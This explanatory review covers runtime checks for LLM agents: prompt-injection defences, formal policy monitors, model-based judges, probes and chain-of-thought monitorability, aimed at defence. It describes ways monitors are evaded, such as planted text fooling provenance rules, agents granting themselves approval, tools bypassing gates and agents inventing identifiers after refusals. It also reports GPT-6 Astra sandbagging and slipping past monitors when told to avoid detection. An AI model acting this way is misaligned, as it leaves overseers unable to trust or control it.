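One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the account and amount, pay it, and email the accountant. A second model reads the emails and extracts the values the program needs, but it has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks those labels against a policy.

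The hidden instruction never reaches the model that chooses the calls, and the program contains only one transfer, so the assistant does not make a second payment. The attacker could still forge an invoice that gives 999 as the plumber's account. The number's label would then show that it came from an email, and a policy that accepts account numbers only from the user's address book would block the payment.

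The separation protects the choice of actions, but the extracted content can still be false, so a summary can repeat a false sentence from an email. The developer must also trust the interpreter, the source labels and the policy. Open-ended requests are harder because the first model has to plan before the agent reads the data. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email's to-do list requires, and a program written before the agent opens the email can't list the steps.

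### Policy code verified in advance

The code that checks a call can contain a mistake. Suppose a developer enforces the daily cap by testing whether each payment v is at most $1,000 but forgets to add the sum s already paid that day. Tests with single payments would all pass. A verifier given the contract "allow v only if s + v ≤ 1,000" would reject the code, because it allows v = 600 when s = 600.

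VeriGuard, a system from Google, uses this approach. According to Dantas and colleagues, it generates a policy for the agent, verifies the policy before deployment and then uses it as a run-time monitor. The proof covers only what is in the contract, so a verified cap would still allow the $600 payment to account 999. The review adds that the policy must be finite and specified in advance.

Automated proof of ordinary code has improved, so this approach may take less work. DafnyPro, a tool for a programming language with a built-in verifier, produced correct proofs for 86 percent of a standard benchmark, 16 percentage points above the previous best. The benchmark consists of general programs, so the rate for agent policies could differ.

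Other tools verify the agent's workflow instead of its policy. AgentProof extracts a graph of the possible steps from a developer's code. In a study of 18 workflows, it found structural defects in 27 percent, and 55 percent failed a policy that required human approval. The method needs a fixed graph, but many agents choose their next step only after reading the last result.

### A test on recorded attacks

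Most of these results come from experiments that the designers set up to test their own systems. In their replay study, Kekatos and colleagues instead used formal rules to check logs of agent runs that other researchers had recorded. No agent ran during the study, so it measures what a monitor would have flagged but not how an agent would have reacted to a block.

The AgentDojo data came mainly from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with no defence in place. The researchers removed runs without usable tool calls, which left 6,680 runs with an attack and 123 without one. The attack succeeded in 1,931 runs. The second dataset, STAC, has 483 attack chains in which each early call looks harmless and the last one does the damage. The researchers also used 571 labelled records from the R-Judge benchmark.

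Each of the five rules required approval before one class of action: deleting something, disabling a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration. At least one rule fired in 70.1 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8 percent of the STAC chains. On STAC, MonPoly, VeriMon and an independently developed monitor all flagged the same 347 chains, so a programming error in one engine is unlikely to explain the result.

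The rules also fired on 36 of the 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, or 29.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 22.0 to 37.8. That rate is too high for a gate, because if one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, the monitor would flag about 42 runs for every attack it caught. Banking was the worst case, with 97.4 percent detection but alarms on 79.2 percent of harmless runs. The detection figures may be too high, because any alarm during a successful attack counts as a detection, even if the user's own legitimate payment triggered it.

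Much of this imprecision comes from the recorded data. AgentDojo gives the agent a single user message, so the user cannot approve anything later. The condition `approved(p)` is therefore never true, and the rule "transfer without earlier approval" flags every transfer, just as a list of risky tool names would. STAC allows several user messages, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain permission before the harmful step.

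For comparison, the researchers examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires agents to get confirmation before making changes. In 52.5 percent of the runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. Approval rules could work as intended on such data, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

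The study then tested rules based on where a recipient came from. One flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. Another flags an email only if its recipient has never appeared in a directory field.

| Rule, tested on GPT-4o runs | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any money action without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
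| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Workspace: any data export without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The harmless samples are small, with 25 banking runs and 46 workspace runs. Across all the models in the AgentDojo archive, the payee rule raised 75 fewer false alarms than the broader rule in 700 harmless banking runs. It can't add any, because it fires only when the broader rule does.

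These rules need a trustworthy record of where each value came from (its provenance), and the logs don't contain one. The researchers had to infer provenance from formatting. They treated an account number as known if it followed a word such as "recipient:" in earlier text, but an attacker can write that text too. When the researchers planted one such line in each flagged run, the rule stopped flagging 94 percent of the banking runs and 99 percent of the workspace runs.

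They closed this gap by accepting a value only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made. The same planted lines no longer fooled the monitor in any run, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still defeat the rule. The weak and strong versions gave identical results on runs without planted lines, so a benchmark without attacks on the monitor would not reveal the difference.

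Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including a timestamp, an approval identifier, the source of the data and the state before and after the call. The harness already has this information when it runs a tool, so recording it should add little overhead.

### Splitting one clause among several monitors

One sentence of a policy may combine conditions that need different kinds of checks. An example is "Send client records only to the accountant, only within 30 days of the client's consent, and never include medical details." The first condition concerns where the data goes, the second when the client consented, and the third what the text means.

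*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) assigns these conditions to separate spatial, temporal and semantic monitors that read the same sequence of events. The spatial monitor represents destinations as a graph, so it can detect, before a record moves, that a new forwarding channel would let the record reach a forbidden place. Each monitor returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. "Presumably" means the verdict comes from a heuristic. The most serious verdict determines the result, and the developer chooses whether a presumed violation goes to a person or leads to a refusal.

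The main test cases involve military medical evacuation. In one, an aircraft receives a protective medical marking, plans a route across the front line, changes its cargo list and then crosses. Each action is permissible alone, but the crossing is a violation because the marked aircraft is now carrying ammunition, as a free-text note shows. To detect the violation, the monitors have to combine evidence about location, earlier events and text.

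On nine evacuation attacks and nine harmless traces, the three monitors together stopped every attack and refused no harmless trace when presumed violations led to refusal. Any single monitor missed 78 percent of the attacks, and the best pair missed 33 percent. A simple check on individual calls missed 67 percent and refused a third of the harmless traces. The attacks were designed around the properties that the monitors check, so these figures show that each monitor adds coverage that the other two lack, but not how well the monitors would perform against other kinds of attack.

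A second experiment used a scripted planner that had no information about the rules but could respond to refusals. Without the gate, the planner violated the policy in 77.0 percent of 400 episodes and always delivered the medical record. With the gate, it never violated the policy and delivered the record in 85.0 percent of episodes. It found a compliant alternative after about four in five refusals. In a smaller test, Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, produced violations in 6 of 12 attacked episodes without the gate and in none of 12 with it.

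The paper also describes attacks on the gate that exposed two serious defects. Three tools could place a record in a forbidden location without passing the spatial check, even though the rule was correct. The agent could also grant itself the release authority that a temporal rule required. The payments assistant would have the same problems if a "schedule payment" tool bypassed the transfer gate, or if the assistant could create the user's approval. The repairs were to test every tool that can produce a restricted effect and to record who issued each approval.

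### From a sentence to a formal rule

All of these designs need someone to decide the rules. Developers can write them by hand, as Wang and colleagues did at first, or ask a language model to draft them. A company's lawyers or managers may know the intended policy but not the formal language, while the developer may know the language but not the policy.

Errors can arise even in a short sentence. "The user must approve payments" has at least three plausible translations:

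- `transfer(p) → ◆ approved`: one approval of anything permits every later payment.
- `transfer(p) → ◆ approved(p)`: approving the plumber once permits any number of payments to the plumber.
- `transfer(p, v) → ◆[0,24h] approved(p, v)`: each payment needs a recent approval of the same payee and amount, although one approval could still cover two equal payments.

All three are valid formulas, and a monitor can enforce any of them exactly. A syntax checker can't tell which one the user meant.

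Dantas and colleagues found the same gap between valid form and correct meaning in the literature. Across several studies, language models produced valid temporal-logic formulas more than 90 percent of the time. On Planetarium, a benchmark for translating descriptions into a formal planning language, GPT-4o's output was valid in 96.1 percent of cases but had the correct meaning in only 24.8 percent. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2 percent. These figures come from older models and planning problems, not safety rules, so they are weak evidence about how often a current model would mistranslate a payment policy. They do show that many syntactically valid translations can have the wrong meaning, in which case a verifier would prove the wrong property.

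When Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to write AgentSpec rules from examples, the rules caught 87.26 percent of risky code, but some covered only the files named in the examples and missed similar ones. For a household robot, o1 turned a warning against dangerous pouring into a ban on all pouring, including watering a plant. For driving, it limited speed in bad weather only in the fast lane. The paper gives 95.56 percent for the robot rules both as precision and as the share of risky cases caught. These are different measures, so their miss rate is unclear.

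A correct formula can also fail if software matches its terms to the wrong tools. In the replay study, Kekatos and colleagues first identified approvals by searching tool names for strings such as "ack", short for "acknowledge". This also matched "Slack", so unrelated tools counted as approvals. Fixing this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6 to 70.1 percent.

Some translation tools reduce these errors by asking the user about ambiguous phrases or by splitting long requirements into smaller ones. Dantas and colleagues found no study that achieved a rate of errors in meaning below 10 percent in open-ended domains. Concrete examples can help the policy's owner, since a manager who can't read the three formulas above can still say whether one approval should allow two payments of $600.

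Rules may also omit something everyone took for granted, such as that a customer number must belong to the customer. In one τ-bench study described in the review, a gate stopped up to 94 percent of forbidden calls by agents built on two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and within the rules. After a refusal, they often invented user identifiers to get past authentication. Rules about the order of calls would not catch an invented identifier unless another check compared it with the real records.

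### What the research covers

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and included 38 studies. Fifteen focus mainly on verification, ten on enforcement and eight on specification, with one study counted under both enforcement and specification. The other six are surveys or describe basic agent designs. Dantas and colleagues conclude that specification limits the whole process, because a stronger verifier can't repair a rule with the wrong meaning. They also found no system that combined sound checks, complete coverage, scalability, correct meaning and preserved utility.

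The review rated seven of the nine main claims it assessed as very low in certainty, usually because each came from one or two studies in a narrow setting. It also found 15 studies available only as preprints.

One person screened the review's original records, and a repeat search in September found ten relevant papers that the first had missed. The review's 38 studies include AgentSpec and VeriGuard but not Progent or CaMeL, so it is better evidence about the formal-methods literature than about defences from computer security.

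### Harms without a crisp rule

The main argument for deterministic checks outside the model is that persuasion doesn't affect them. A persuasive email may change what the assistant proposes, but it doesn't change whether account 999 is on an approved list. The same inputs always give the same verdict, and an auditor can trace a refusal to a particular rule. The check also stays in place when the company switches to another model. This argument holds only if the check's inputs are protected from tampering. The planted "recipient:" lines show how an attacker can make a deterministic rule give the wrong verdict without misleading the model.

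A fair objection to written rules is that many harms don't correspond to a clear condition on a tool call. An email with a normal recipient and format may still reveal a tenant's pregnancy, give dangerous advice or mislead a client. The R-Judge results support this objection. Most of its unsafe records involve the meaning of text, and the five formal rules flagged only 23.6 percent of them, while also flagging 16.3 percent of the safe records. More rules about approvals would probably not help much with those cases.

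One response is to enforce a stricter rule that code can check. For example, the rule could allow the assistant to email only the accountant, which would prevent leaks to everyone else whatever the emails contain. This works well for narrow jobs. But an assistant that handles all of a landlord's correspondence has to write to tenants, builders and banks, so the rule would block much of its work. It also wouldn't stop the assistant from telling the accountant something private.

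Another reply is to divide the work as in rule 1 of the assistant's policy, so that code checks the recipient and a learned judge decides only what the text reveals. The multi-aspect framework allows such a judge and marks its verdicts as presumptive. The tested version used a fixed list of words, which an attacker could avoid by paraphrasing. A better judge would catch more paraphrases, but the guarantee for the whole rule would then depend on how often the judge is wrong.

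## Monitors that judge with a model

Rule 1 of the assistant's policy, which keeps personal data from unapproved recipients, needs a judge because much personal data has no pattern that code can match. A program that searched emails for the word "baby" would flag an order for a baby gate and miss a tenant's remark about morning sickness.

The rule "Do nothing beyond what the user asked" is harder still to check, because the monitor must compare an action with a request in ordinary language. Suppose the user asks the payments assistant to pay the plumber and let the accountant know, and the assistant forwards the whole email thread to the accountant. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, but whether the assistant went too far depends on what the user meant and what else the thread contains. A language model can estimate this by reading the request and the email, but it will sometimes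 be wrong.

### Misses, false alarms and the ROC curve

A judge usually returns a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the gate blocks. Ray asked each model in his experiments to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely a proposed action was to break a safety, security, privacy, authorisation or financial policy. For a threshold θ, the judge has two error rates:

miss rate β(θ) = P(score < θ | the action violates the rule)

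false-alarm rate α(θ) = P(score ≥ θ | the action is permitted)

If the gate blocks on every alarm, its false-block rate equals the false-alarm rate. A hypothetical judge might sort the assistant's emails into three levels of risk.

| Judge's rating | Share of violating emails | Share of permitted emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 2% |
| Medium | 30% | 8% |
| Low | 10% | 90% |

A gate that blocks only high ratings misses 40 percent of violations and stops 2 percent of permitted emails. If it also blocks medium ratings, both error rates are 10 percent. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs of error rates for every threshold.

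The area under the curve (AUC) is a common summary. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted action, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gives 1. A developer can't predict from the AUC how a particular gate will perform. Ray found three judges with an AUC of about 0.81 whose curves differed visibly at low false-alarm rates, where most gates would have to operate.

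### When violations are rare

Neither error rate says what share of alarms are real, because that also depends on how common violations are. Suppose one action in 10,000 breaks the rule, and a judge misses 10 percent of violations and raises false alarms on 1 percent of permitted actions. In a million actions, the counts are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
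| Permitted actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only about one in 112 alarms is real. A person who reviewed them all would read more than 10,000 alarms to find 90 violations. For half the alarms to be real at the same miss rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent, less than a hundredth of its original value.

The same judge would look much better on a test set with equal numbers of violations and permitted actions, where about 99 percent of its alarms would be real. To predict the workload, a developer therefore needs the two error rates and an estimate of how often violations happen in use.

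### Better trade-offs need better information

Ray's second theorem concerns the best trade-off between the two error rates that a gate can achieve with given information. It applies a result that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933. Let x be everything the gate knows about a proposal, and define the likelihood ratio

L(x) = P(x | violation) / P(x | permitted).

A rule that uses only x and misses at most a share β of violations makes the fewest false blocks when it blocks every proposal whose ratio exceeds some cut-off and, where necessary, randomly blocks some of those exactly at the cut-off.

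In the email example, the ratios are 30 for high ratings, 3.75 for medium and about 0.11 for low. To miss at most 25 percent of violations, the gate should block all emails rated high and a random half of those rated medium. It then catches 60 + 15 = 75 percent of violations and blocks 2 + 4 = 6 percent of permitted emails. Catching one more percent of all violations means blocking about 0.03 percent of all permitted emails if the extra blocks come from the high group, 0.27 percent if they come from the medium group and 9 percent if they come from the low group. Any other way of catching 75 percent would therefore block more permitted emails, because it would replace some blocks with ones from a lower-rated group.

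Software wrapped around the judge can't improve on this if it receives only the same three ratings, because the result is still a rule based on those ratings, and the theorem covers every such rule. The same applies to an ensemble, a group of judges whose outputs the gate combines, once x includes all the information available to the group.

Additional information can lower the curve. Suppose the harness also records whether the user or text returned by a tool prompted each email, and that medium-rated emails prompted by tool text make up 27 percent of all violations and 1 percent of all permitted emails. Blocking these emails and all high-rated ones gives a miss rate of 13 percent and a false-block rate of 3 percent. Without that record, the best rule with the same miss rate would block 9.2 percent of permitted emails.

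The theorem describes the best possible use of the information, and a real judge may fall well short of it. Extra context could even confuse a judge that uses a fixed prompt. A developer can therefore get better results from the same information by using a better judge or adding a second one that makes different mistakes. Ray averaged the scores of three judges on AgentDojo and got an AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.814 for the best single judge, but he did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

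The theorem also assumes that the gate's decisions don't change what the agent proposes next. Ray constructs two systems whose judges have the same ROC curve and whose agents behave identically until an action is blocked. After a block, one agent stops safely and the other may propose a new violation. The second agent's gate has to keep blocking, so it stops more permitted actions. No test on recorded traces could have predicted this difference. In 389 paired runs with a real agent, 34 attacks succeeded only without a gate and 5 succeeded only with one. Some of those 5 may be due to random variation between runs.

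### Twenty-three judges on one test

Ray compared 23 judges, including small open models, commercial models and dedicated safety classifiers, on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo. He treated the 97 user tasks as permitted and the 35 injected attack goals as violations. Their AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. After correction for multiple comparisons, no judge was reliably better than Gemma 2 9B, a small open model that scored 0.813. The sample was too small to show that any two judges were equally good. Larger models did not consistently score higher.

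Llama Guard 3, Meta's content-safety classifier, shows how much a judge's performance can depend on the kind of violation. On 60 labelled tool calls that Ray assembled, it flagged 85 percent of the violations and 9 percent of the permitted calls. On the AgentDojo instructions, it flagged 54 percent of the violations, with almost the same false-alarm rate, 10 percent. According to Ray, the detection rate fell because Llama Guard's categories of harmful content only partly match violations of an agent's policy.

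The test itself may also have contributed to the drop. The AgentDojo items are instructions without the earlier conversation or the source of the text, which a judge may need to tell a user's request from an attacker's. A panel of models from seven vendors agreed with one another more than with the labels. The results are good evidence that doing well on one test is not enough reason to trust a judge on another, but weaker evidence about how these judges would perform with the full trace.

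### A certificate that blocking everything can satisfy

A developer who can't make the judge perfect may still want a guaranteed limit on misses. Ray uses conformal calibration, a statistical method that chooses the threshold from labelled examples without assuming any particular distribution of scores. Let δ be the largest acceptable chance that a run contains a missed violation, and H the maximum number of proposals in a run. The developer collects n violating actions, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

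k = ⌊(n + 1)δ / H⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. If k is 0, the gate blocks everything.

Suppose the developer has 19 past violations, each run has one proposal and δ is 10 percent. Then k = 2, and the gate blocks any action that scores at least as high as the second-lowest example. If a new violation comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses the violation only if its score takes one of the lowest two places, and the probability of that is 2/20, or 10 percent. For longer runs, the method divides δ among the H steps, because the chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step.

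The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the violations used for calibration must be statistically interchangeable with those the gate will encounter. This assumption may fail if the developer collected examples from emails to accountants and the assistant now writes to tenants. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples and runs, so a particular gate could have a higher miss rate than the target.

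The method puts no limit on false blocks, so a gate that blocks everything meets any target, and the method defaults to that gate when it has too few examples. With 19 examples and a 2 percent target, (n + 1)δ is 0.4, so k is 0 and the gate blocks everything. For runs of 50 steps and a 5 percent target, the developer would need at least 999 labelled violations to get a threshold that lets any action through. Calibrating on whole runs removes the factor of 50, but then the runs must be exchangeable.

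Ray found this problem in practice. He repeatedly split the AgentDojo items in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. With a target of missing at most 5 percent of violations, all 23 judges produced a gate that blocked everything. At a 10 percent target, Gemma 2 9B missed 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of permitted items. At 20 percent, it missed 13.8 percent of violations, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4 percent, so the test didn't confirm that it met the target.

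An attacker who can alter the text the judge reads breaks the exchangeability assumption. If such changes raise the miss rate by at most η per step, the limit on unsafe runs becomes δ + Hη. A developer who knew η could calibrate to a stricter target, but verifying such a bound for changes in wording is an open problem. Ray tested one fixed alteration at a single threshold, and it raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

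### What a judge can read

At a minimum, a judge reads a record of the agent's actions: the tool calls, their arguments and what the tools returned. An operator can provide this record no matter which company supplies the model, and a forbidden payment has to appear in it. But the record may not show why the agent acted.

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. Including these steps in the judge's input can give the judge evidence of the agent's motive. If the assistant writes "the email tells me to send the money to account 999", the judge can see that the instruction came from the email. The full text may be available only to the model's provider. Codex users, for example, receive a short summary.

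A third source is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces each word. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers. Running a probe takes very little computation because the model has already computed the activations, but it requires access to the model's internals.

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) compared probes with judges that read text. They gave harmful requests to open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, and each monitor had to predict from the reasoning whether the final answer would be safe. The probe took the activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning, compressed them to 50 numbers and applied logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier.

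For one 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmful requests, the probe's F1 scores were 69.1, 71.1 and 73.7. The F1 score combines the share of safe answers identified with the share of "safe" predictions that were right. GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model that read the text, scored 52.1, 50.9 and 55.0. The probe also beat human annotators in a smaller test of 60 examples. Annotators who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, and interviews suggested that the first group had learned to rely on irrelevant features such as length.

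In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not help, then gave the harmful instructions anyway. A judge that took this reasoning at face value would wrongly predict a refusal. The probe's predictions were sometimes useful 50 sentences before the reasoning ended, which would leave time to stop the model.

The probe's advantage was less consistent on a measure that covers all thresholds. For two other models, a text classifier applied to each paragraph matched or beat the probe. The experiment was also about refusals in small open models, so it doesn't show that a probe could recognise an unauthorised payment in a long agent run.

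### Passing doubtful cases to a dearer check

A cascade runs a check that uses little compute on every action and sends only the suspicious ones to a check that uses more. With the earlier figures, a probe run on a million actions would pass 10,089 of them to a language model. If the language model also misses 10 percent of the violations it receives and raises false alarms on 1 percent of the rest, the cascade produces 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones. Nearly half the alarms are real, and the language model processes only about 1 percent of the actions.

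Using the two checks in sequence misses more violations. The first check misses 10 out of 100, and the second misses 9 of the remaining 90, for a total of 19. A developer can lower the first threshold so that the first check misses fewer violations, but this sends more cases to the second judge and uses more compute. The calculation also assumes that the second judge is as accurate on suspicious cases as on ordinary ones. This is optimistic, because a language model may wrongly flag the same permitted actions that a probe does.

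Anthropic and Google DeepMind use cascades to detect attempts to misuse their models. In Anthropic's system, a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent to a second stage, which combines the probe with a language-model classifier. The system refuses 0.05 percent of production traffic, down from 0.38 percent for its predecessor, and uses about a fortieth of the computation of a classifier that reads every exchange. Google DeepMind found that a probe that passed 8 percent of cases to its Gemini 2.5 Flash model made fewer errors than Flash alone.

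Google DeepMind also found that a common type of probe, which averages its signal over the whole input, missed 99 percent of attacks in long inputs because averaging diluted the signal from the harmful part. This weakness matters for agents, whose traces can be very long. A redesigned probe that uses the strongest signal within a short window missed 3 percent. Both companies tested their systems on harmful requests, so the figures may not carry over to judging an agent's tool calls.

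### How much written reasoning reveals

Written reasoning is useful to a monitor only if it contains the relevant evidence in readable form. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses "monitorability" to mean whether a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning that the model is taking dangerous actions. This differs from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Reasoning can omit much of that process and still reveal a forbidden plan. It fails as evidence if the model writes illegible or encoded text, or does the necessary reasoning without writing it down.

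OpenAI measured monitorability in a study called *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes its 13 evaluations, which cover 24 environments and take three forms:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint to a question, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, which experts list in advance. The monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
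- Outcome tests use a property that researchers can measure independently, such as whether a program cheats in order to pass its tests. The monitor has to predict that property.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the agent's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only its actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor. For one agent, o4-mini, monitors also improved faster with extra computation when they could read the reasoning than when they couldn't.

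The comparison probably overstates the value of reasoning for rules about plain actions. Many of the tests require the monitor to work out why a model gave an answer or which method it used, and the answer may not show either, but a monitor can see a second transfer to the plumber in the calls. The main metric, g-mean², also does not account for how rare violations are. It multiplies the share of positive cases that a monitor finds by the share of negative cases that it correctly passes, so the judge in the base-rate example would score 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89 even though over 99 percent of its alarms were false.

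*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found much lower monitorability from actions alone. A looped model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes each word. In several hand-picked examples from a 1.4-billion-parameter model, more loops led to shorter final answers that no longer mentioned the cue that had influenced them, though the reasoning still mentioned it. The "action" in these tasks was an answer to a question, not a tool call.

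OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match the capability of a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. However, the smaller model uses more computation each time it runs, and is slightly less capable than the larger model would be with the same computation. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once, and one of them departed noticeably from the trend.

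Asking the model follow-up questions can also help a monitor. After the model had answered, the researchers asked it, for example, whether it had made meaningful use of a hint, and gave the monitor the new reasoning as well. This improved detection, especially when the model's initial reasoning was brief. Showing the monitor only the follow-up answers helped less. Follow-up questions can be reserved for suspicious cases, like the second stage of a cascade.

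OpenAI later released the code for its metric and some of the evaluations, but not those that rely on private or restricted data, so outside researchers can't repeat the whole study.

### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

The 2025 study found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, had not noticeably reduced monitorability in two large training runs. OpenAI warned that this might change at a larger scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that its new flagship model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths, even when the monitor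 could read the full context rather than only the reasoning.

OpenAI's most serious findings came from adversarial tests, in which researchers told Astra to avoid detection. Astra could then deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. These tests don't measure how often it would do either in ordinary use. But the standard tests, which included no such instruction, also showed a decline.

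*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the system card, quotes one measure of the change. Researchers instructed models to control the form of their reasoning. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text) long, Astra succeeded in 60.9 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 percent. OpenAI regards low control as desirable because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it.

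The cause of the decline is disputed. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI attributes it to the model's greater intelligence, not to changes in its design or to training that penalised what it wrote. The commentary replies that the drop is larger than earlier trends would predict, and notes that Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, which, like the loops described above, allows more computation without written words. OpenAI says this technique had minimal effect. If Korbak is right, the next models will probably be harder to monitor whatever design their developers choose.

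### Whether to rely on written reasoning

The argument for relying on written reasoning is that a model can't complete some tasks without writing out intermediate steps. If a harmful plan requires such steps, some of the plan should appear in the text. OpenAI adds that training rewards reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer, and that models have little incentive to hide reasoning that developers never penalise. The Astra tests give this argument some support. OpenAI found no sign that the model could conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and when researchers gave it secret mathematical side tasks, a monitor that read everything detected the work every time.

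One premise is weakening because models can do more without writing anything down. The commentary reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra far better than earlier GPT models at solving mathematical problems with no written reasoning. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result. The commentary also objects to a second premise, because a task may require written reasoning without requiring the model to write down the part that would incriminate it. The mathematical side tasks don't settle this, because the monitor knew to look for irrelevant mathematics.

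Evidence from a monitor also becomes harder to interpret as monitorability declines. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, the monitor may have detected a smaller share of its misbehaviour, or both. The number of flags can't distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI has other evidence of improvement from tests that check behaviour directly.

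How much this matters depends on the rule. A judge can check the cap on daily payments without reading the model's reasoning, and can find evidence of many destructive acts in the tool calls. Korbak says that monitors that read both the reasoning and the actions still work reliably in practice, and the commentary accepts that actions remain hard to hide. Deliberate underperformance is different, because a poor answer is not a forbidden action. According to the system card passage quoted in the commentary, OpenAI probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to underperform covertly.

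## Estimating the risk of a violation ahead of time

Predictive monitoring estimates the chance that a run will reach a violation at some later step, so the monitor can intervene while the agent still has time to change course. This helps when a check on the next action isn't enough. A gate can block a payment but not keep a deadline from passing, and a check on a car's next command may come too late for the car to brake in time. However, predictive monitoring will also interrupt some runs that would have ended without a violation.

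### A two-state example

Suppose the payments assistant is working through an inbox. In a state called "start", it handles ordinary mail. It then has a 0.8 probability of finishing the job and a 0.2 probability of opening an email that requests payment to an unfamiliar account, which moves it to a state called "risky". From "risky", it has a 0.25 probability of paying the account without approval, which is a violation. Otherwise it sets the email aside and returns to "start".

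This model is a Markov chain, which means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Let S be the chance of ever reaching a violation from "start", and R the chance from "risky":

S = 0.2R

R = 0.25 + 0.75S

Solving the two equations gives S ≈ 5.9 percent and R ≈ 29.4 percent. R is higher than 25 percent because an assistant that returns to "start" may enter "risky" again.

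A monitor with a 20 percent threshold does nothing while the assistant is in "start" and intervenes when it enters "risky". If the monitor intervenes by halting the run, it will stop 200 of every 1,000 runs. About 59 of those would have ended in a violation and 141 would have finished normally, so the completion rate falls from 94.1 to 80 percent. The monitor could instead ask the user, who refuses each such payment and lets the assistant continue. Every run would then finish without a violation, but the user would have to answer about 250 questions per 1,000 runs.

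### How ProbGuard estimates the risk

Developers don't know these probabilities in advance, so Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, estimate them from recorded runs. The first version of their paper called the system Pro2Guard. It works in four steps:

1. The developer chooses yes-or-no conditions, such as "the fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on". Each combination of answers is a state. The developer also rules out impossible states and transitions.
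2. A program counts how often one state followed another in the recorded runs. It adds a small constant α to the count of every possible transition and converts the counts into probabilities.
3. A probabilistic model checker calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe state from each state. For example, the rule `P<0.05 [F microwave_hazard]` requires the chance of eventually reaching the hazard to be below 5 percent.
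4. While the agent runs, the monitor identifies the current state before each decision and compares its risk with the threshold. If the risk is too high, the monitor can ask the user, prompt the language model to reconsider, or take a fixed action such as halting the run.

Adding α gives possible events a nonzero probability even if they are missing from the sample. Suppose the assistant left "start" 40 times, finishing the job 32 times and entering "risky" 8 times. If a direct violation from "start" is also possible and α is 1, the estimated probabilities are 33/43 for finishing, 9/43 for entering "risky" and 1/43, or 2.3 percent, for a direct violation, which never happened in the sample. This is cautious when data are scarce, but the 2.3 percent comes from α and not from the agent's behaviour.

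### Results in simulated homes and on simulated roads

The household experiment ran an LLM agent on SafeAgentBench, where hazards include putting metal objects in a microwave. It compared ProbGuard with AgentSpec, the rule language described earlier.

| Check | Runs that became unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| AgentSpec | 19.79% | 59.38% |
| ProbGuard, halt at 10% risk | 2.60% | 10.42% |
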